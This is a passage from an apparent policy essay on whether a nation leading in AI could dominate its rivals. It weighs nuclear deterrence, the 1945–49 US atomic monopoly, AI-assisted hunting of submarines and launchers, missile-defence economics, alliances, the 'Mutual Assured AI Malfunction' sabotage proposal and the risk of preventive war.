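That plan is close to Dolman's proposal to seize low orbit. Bleddyn Bowen, who sees little military value in activity around the Moon, criticises Dolman's reasoning in *War in Space* (2020). He thinks low orbit is more like a coastline, where ships are always within reach of guns on the shore, than like Dolman's strait. Countries can jam, hack or shoot at anything overhead from the ground, so control of orbit will usually be partial and temporary. That control is also useful only to the extent that it helps forces on Earth. The Taliban had no satellites and could not attack American ones, so the United States had complete command of space throughout the Afghan war, but it still lost.

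Daniel Deudney accepts much more of Dolman's premise but objects more strongly to the conclusion. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that no other power could check a state that controlled orbit, so its subjects would have only its word that it would remain benign. Deudney also warns that people who learned to steer large asteroids away from the Earth could steer them towards it. An asteroid would take years to arrive, so it would be a poor weapon for winning a war, but it could still be a terrible threat.

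Bowen's evidence comes from surveillance and communications satellites, while Deudney is thinking of weapons in orbit that could strike anywhere. Which of them is right about a future leading nation depends largely on whether such weapons could also stop a rival's nuclear missiles.

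## How nuclear weapons and alliances limit a leader

The United States and South Korea together produce about a thousand times as much as North Korea, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours in 2026. They still can't make the North Korean government do much against its will. James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist, uses the same example in the AGI collection from Perry World House. He argues that even a country with massive AI-driven growth could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival or force it to give way on anything it cared about enough.

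Before 1945, an attacker usually had to defeat a country's army before it could destroy the cities behind it, so a country's safety depended on its forces, its economy and its allies. Nuclear missiles let a country destroy an enemy's cities without defeating its army first. A country with second-strike capability, meaning that it can retaliate after a nuclear attack, can destroy its enemy's cities even while it is losing on the ground. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A much richer country can therefore lose a nuclear crisis if it cares less about what is at stake.

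Russia is a clearer example than North Korea of how nuclear weapons limit a richer country. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, by Winter-Levy's figure, but since 2022 the United States has armed Ukraine without sending troops to fight, largely for fear of nuclear war. North Korea also has Chinese protection and artillery that can reach Seoul. It had no nuclear weapons from the end of the Korean War in 1953 until about 2006, and nobody invaded it in that time.

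The objection also has limits. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the rest depend on allies who might not risk their own cities for them. Fearon's argument applies to a country's vital interests, and he accepts that better weapons could still decide who holds marginal territory.

### Why a few surviving warheads matter

If a rival has 300 warheads and the leader destroys 99 per cent of them in a surprise attack, three are left. The Hiroshima bomb killed at least 70,000 people, and most modern warheads are several times as powerful, so three could kill more people than the United States lost in the Second World War.

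The leader would also have to plan for bad luck. The odds below are based on each warhead having the same chance of surviving, independently of the others.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number left out of 300 | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

Missile defence would help the leader a great deal. If it destroyed 99 per cent of the rival's warheads and its defences stopped nine in ten of the rest, its chance of escaping unharmed would rise from 5 per cent to 74 per cent. It would still run a one-in-four risk of losing at least one city. The rival could restore the earlier odds by expanding its arsenal to 3,000 warheads, because a strike and defences that together stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still let three through. These odds also assume that each warhead survives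 independently, but a single submarine can carry as many as 200, so one that escaped could do far more damage than the averages indicate.

Strategists disagree about how much partial success is worth. Most academics think that losing even a few cities would make victory meaningless. Winter-Levy explained that American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. A leader who accepted damage limitation might use a capability that was 99 per cent effective to make threats, or even to attack in a desperate crisis.

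### When only the United States had the bomb

The closest thing to a historical test came between 1945, when the United States first used nuclear weapons, and August 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested one. During those years the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States also had around half of the world's manufacturing, while the Soviet Union had lost some 27 million people and much of its industry in the war.

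The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not dominate the Soviet Union. In those four years Stalin tightened his control of eastern Europe, communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The Americans sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade, but none of those aircraft could carry an atomic bomb. The blockade failed because the Western allies supplied the city by air.

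One explanation is that the monopoly was weaker than it looked. The historian David Rosenberg found that the United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948, with roughly 30 aircraft able to drop them. In 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that it would kill up to 2.7 million people, a tenth of Soviet losses in the Second World War, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Meanwhile, the Red Army might have overrun western Europe.

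American leaders also didn't want to use their advantage. Winter-Levy said they doubted the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and they didn't want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor. In 1948 President Truman told his advisers that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. His government spent about $13 billion rebuilding western Europe, whose companies later competed with American ones. It also thought it had more time before the Soviet Union built a bomb, which American intelligence in July 1949 considered most likely to happen in 1953.

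A threat that seems overwhelming can also make a rival more stubborn. David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin saw American pressure, rather than an immediate attack, as the main danger, and became less willing to compromise so that nobody would think the bomb had frightened him.

The case counts against the idea that a large lead in wealth and weapons automatically brings control. It is weaker evidence about a leader that wants control and can build weapons quickly, because a country whose factories doubled their output every month would not have been short of bombs for three years.

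In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined about 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another country to change its behaviour. Threats by nuclear states worked about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 32 per cent for threats by other states. They argue this is because nuclear weapons deter attacks well but are a poor tool for taking things, since using them would do the attacker enormous harm and wreck whatever it wanted.

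In 2013 Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, studied 20 crises between nuclear powers and found that the country with more warheads was more likely to get its way. This is partly compatible with Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding, because Kroenig compared nuclear states with one another. Sechser and Fuhrmann's figures may also understate the value of nuclear weapons, since a weak country may give in before anyone threatens it. But their explanation doesn't fully apply to AI. A leader's threat to use a robot army would be easier to believe than a threat to drop a nuclear bomb, because the army could seize a port without destroying it. That could make coercion of a rival without nuclear weapons much more effective than it has been.

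### Whether AI could find or stop the missiles

Long before modern AI, some scholars thought nuclear deterrence was weakening. In 2006 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled an American surprise attack on Russia and concluded that it could plausibly destroy every Russian long-range nuclear weapon. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) they argued that more accurate missiles and better sensors were making arsenals everywhere easier to destroy. Greater accuracy also allows smaller warheads. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale draws on Lieber and Press's work to suggest that a surprise attack with such warheads might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders less reluctant to order one.

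According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, Lieber and Press repeated their 2006 warning 17 years later, with more emphasis on conventional wars that push a country towards nuclear threats. This partly supports Fearon, because a country losing a conventional war might use its nuclear weapons to stop the winner. Rivals also respond by building more warheads. China had about 300 in 2020 and about 600 in 2025, so destroying 99 per cent of them would now leave about six.

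Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, considered whether AI could finish the job.

| What the leader would have to do | How AI might help | Why it would still be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Find every submarine | Combine faint signals from many sensors | The search area covers tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean |
| Find every mobile launcher | Sort satellite images much faster than people | Launchers move, hide and travel among decoys |
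| Disable command networks | Find flaws in software | Countries keep separate backups, and British submarines carry sealed orders |
| Stop the surviving missiles | Tell warheads from decoys | Decoys are cheap, and not every nuclear weapon arrives by missile |

The leader would have to do most of this at once, within minutes or hours, and could not rehearse it against the real targets. Lalwani asked what a president would do if officials said that an AI system knew the position of every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president would have to trust that the system had identified every decoy, and would risk the country's cities if it was wrong. Edward Geist of RAND argues that some of these search problems may be impossible for any computer to solve. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

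Missile defence is the clearest case so far in which spending has not bought safety. Winter-Levy said the United States was considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. By his thousandfold comparison, that cost is about a century of North Korea's output.

Pimpale thinks AI could change the economics of missile defense by the mid-2030s. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker has the cost advantage. If AI did the engineering and paperwork, the interceptor might cost $100,000, and the advantage would shift to the defender.

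His example needs a hundredfold fall in cost, but he forecasts a tenfold one, which would only bring the interceptor's cost down to the missile's. His evidence supports an even smaller fall. Research and administration account for roughly half of spending at one American rocket company and 70 per cent at another, so if AI made both free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A larger fall would require much cheaper production as well. The rival's costs would also have to stay high, which is doubtful if its AI is only months behind.

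An industrial explosion would threaten deterrence more than cheaper engineering would. A leader with a hundred times its rival's output could spend ten dollars to counter every dollar the rival spent and still use a smaller share of its economy. The rival could keep responding with more launchers and decoys only if it could afford enough of them. Many countermeasures, such as covering roads with netting, are cheap, but they may not be enough against a vastly larger industry.

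Winter-Levy pointed out that rivals would notice a country filling the oceans with sensors or building a huge missile defence, and would have time to react. He worries more about a sudden improvement in how AI analyses intelligence that a country already collects, because nobody outside would know about it. If the country improved faster than its rivals adapted, an attack could briefly look feasible. During the Cold War the US Navy became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to destroy all of Moscow's nuclear forces.

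AI can also help forces hide. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and six RAND colleagues (2026) advise American forces to use AI for deception. On present evidence, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better case for the next decade or so. Their confidence depends on AI progressing gradually, and both said that a very fast jump could change their conclusion.

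Trying to preserve deterrence could be dangerous. A country that feared for its arsenal might let junior officers launch missiles, or plan to fire at the first warning of an attack. Either step would make its forces harder to disarm and an accidental war more likely.

### What rivals could do before the lead is decisive

Other countries could form a coalition against a leader before it was able to disarm them. Against a leader with 40 per cent of world output, the coalition could have up to 60 per cent, but against one with 99 per cent, it would have little to use except its members' nuclear weapons.

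Such coalitions have formed in some cases but not others. European powers combined against Napoleon and Hitler, but in ancient China the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals between 230 and 221 BC because they failed to work together for long enough. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), Jack Levy and William Thompson examined five centuries of European alliances and found that great powers tended to unite against a state with a dominant army, but not against the leading naval and trading power. Britain at its height could threaten distant colonies but had little ability to march on Paris or Berlin. Rivals might respond to a leader that grew rich through AI and space industry more as they did to Britain, at least until it built a robot army.

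Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that other countries could also press the leader to share its AI models by threatening war or withholding parts essential for making chips. An alliance that included the whole chip supply chain would be much harder to pressure by withholding parts.

Trade restrictions can also start wars. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off oil to Japan, which imported about 80 per cent of its supply from America. Japan's economy was about a fifth the size of the American one, and several of its leaders doubted that it could win a long war. Japan attacked in December anyway because its leaders expected it to be weaker later.

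States have usually used sabotage and air strikes against countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear programme and raised the idea with Moscow in 1963, but China tested a bomb the following year without interference. The success of a strike can also be temporary. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the 1981 raid led Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret weapons programme.

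### "Superintelligence Strategy"

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to keep competition over AI stable. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Each would threaten to disable the other's project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers deter each other because each can destroy the other.

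Under this plan, governments would agree in advance on a ladder of responses. They would begin with spying and covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only if those failed. Building data centres far from cities would reduce deaths. The main red line would be fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. The plan also calls for inspections, and for governments to avoid protecting data centres so heavily that rivals take it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

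Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. If a project costs $500 billion and success is worth $10 trillion, racing makes sense whenever the chance of escaping sabotage is above 5 per cent. Nuclear deterrence is different because retaliation destroys far more than the attacker would lose by not attacking.

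Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that the threat would still be useful because it would force the racing country to spend money on protection, steer it away from the riskiest methods, and give others time to see what it intended. That is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but a weaker defence of it as deterrence.

They also report disagreements about detection. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that governments would recognise the danger in time. David Abecassis argues that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would more likely take months or years. They also think vague red lines can work, since nobody has tested how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. But automation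 may increase so gradually that no single month seems like the right time to attack.

They answer the charge that sabotage is aggressive by saying that the real aggression is a bid for complete dominance. A government that thought it was building medical research tools would be unlikely to agree. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* therefore proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want the United States to concentrate on surviving whatever rivals do with AI, rather than racing or trying to hold everyone back.

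The proposal concerns software, but sabotage might work better against a slow industrial build-up. A government can easily hide an AI model's weights, but robot factories or a lunar industry would be visible for years. Destroying unmanned machines on the Moon would kill nobody, so a threat to do so might be more credible, although the leader could still retaliate on Earth.

### Whether an AGI race invites preventive war

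A country starts a preventive war because it expects to be in a worse position later. Suppose a war today would leave a rival with 25 per cent of what the two countries are disputing, after counting the damage, and a war in five years would leave it with nothing. The leader could offer the rival 30 per cent forever, and both sides would do better than by fighting. But in five years nothing would stop the leader from taking it back. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can make war attractive even when a better deal exists.

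Nuclear weapons give a rival much less reason to start a war today, because the war could destroy it. They also make it hard for the leader to break its promises, as long as the rival keeps its second-strike capability. The danger of war is greatest if the rival thinks AI is about to eliminate that capability.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, judge that such a war is unlikely. They think a country would be more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The risk therefore comes from the leader as much as from its rivals, because a country with AGI might be tempted to disable other projects while it still could.

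Beliefs about the technology matter more than the technology itself. Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House collection, points out that a government could attack because it wrongly believed a rival was about to become invincible. He also notes that China might be content to let American companies go first, then steal or copy their work and put it to better use. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which the participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concludes from a later RAND paper that explaining the power of advanced AI to policymakers could make war more likely.

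Katzke (2025) argues that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence is also a case against it. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, and governments put survival first, then racing to build it gives rivals a reason to attack. The paper calls this a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. Cooperation is easier here than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but it still requires each government to be fairly confident about what the other is doing in secret.

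### A leader that never gives cause for war

The leader in Davidson's Forethought essay outgrows the others without attacking anyone. Fearon's argument doesn't show that rivals could stop this. A nuclear arsenal makes a country very dangerous to invade, but its government could hardly threaten to destroy New York to stop the American economy from growing. The leader has nuclear weapons too, so carrying out the threat would be suicidal. No single year's growth would be a big enough reason for war, even if thirty years of it left the rival with 1 per cent of world output.

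Nuclear weapons therefore protect a follower much better against conquest than against being outgrown economically. A follower with a secure arsenal could keep its territory and government. But it would have less say over trade, technology and the asteroids, since few people would believe a threat of nuclear war over an asteroid. The leader's wealth would give it influence over almost everyone, but not the "complete world domination" in Bostrom's definition, unless it later found a way to disarm the other nuclear powers.

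Rivals would know that the leader might look for one. Davidson does not explain how the leader could convince them that it would keep its promise to respect their sovereignty. Forethought recommends giving countries outside the leading AGI project large benefits as well as reassurances, because fear of a world government could drive them to steal models, cut corners on safety or attack.

Past attempts at reassurance are discouraging. In 1946 the United States offered to hand its atomic bombs over to international control, but only after inspections were in place everywhere else. The Soviet Union refused, since it would have had to open its own laboratories while the Americans still had the bomb. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for promises from Russia and other countries to respect its borders, but Russia invaded 20 years later.

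AI might help with verification, for example by checking what computers in a data centre are doing without revealing commercial secrets. Inspectors could then confirm that the leader was not building a particular weapon this year, but they could not guarantee what a later government would do. Leaving other countries able to retaliate would reassure them more dependably. The leader would have to accept limits on its own missile defences, and so keep its cities vulnerable to countries it could easily outspend.
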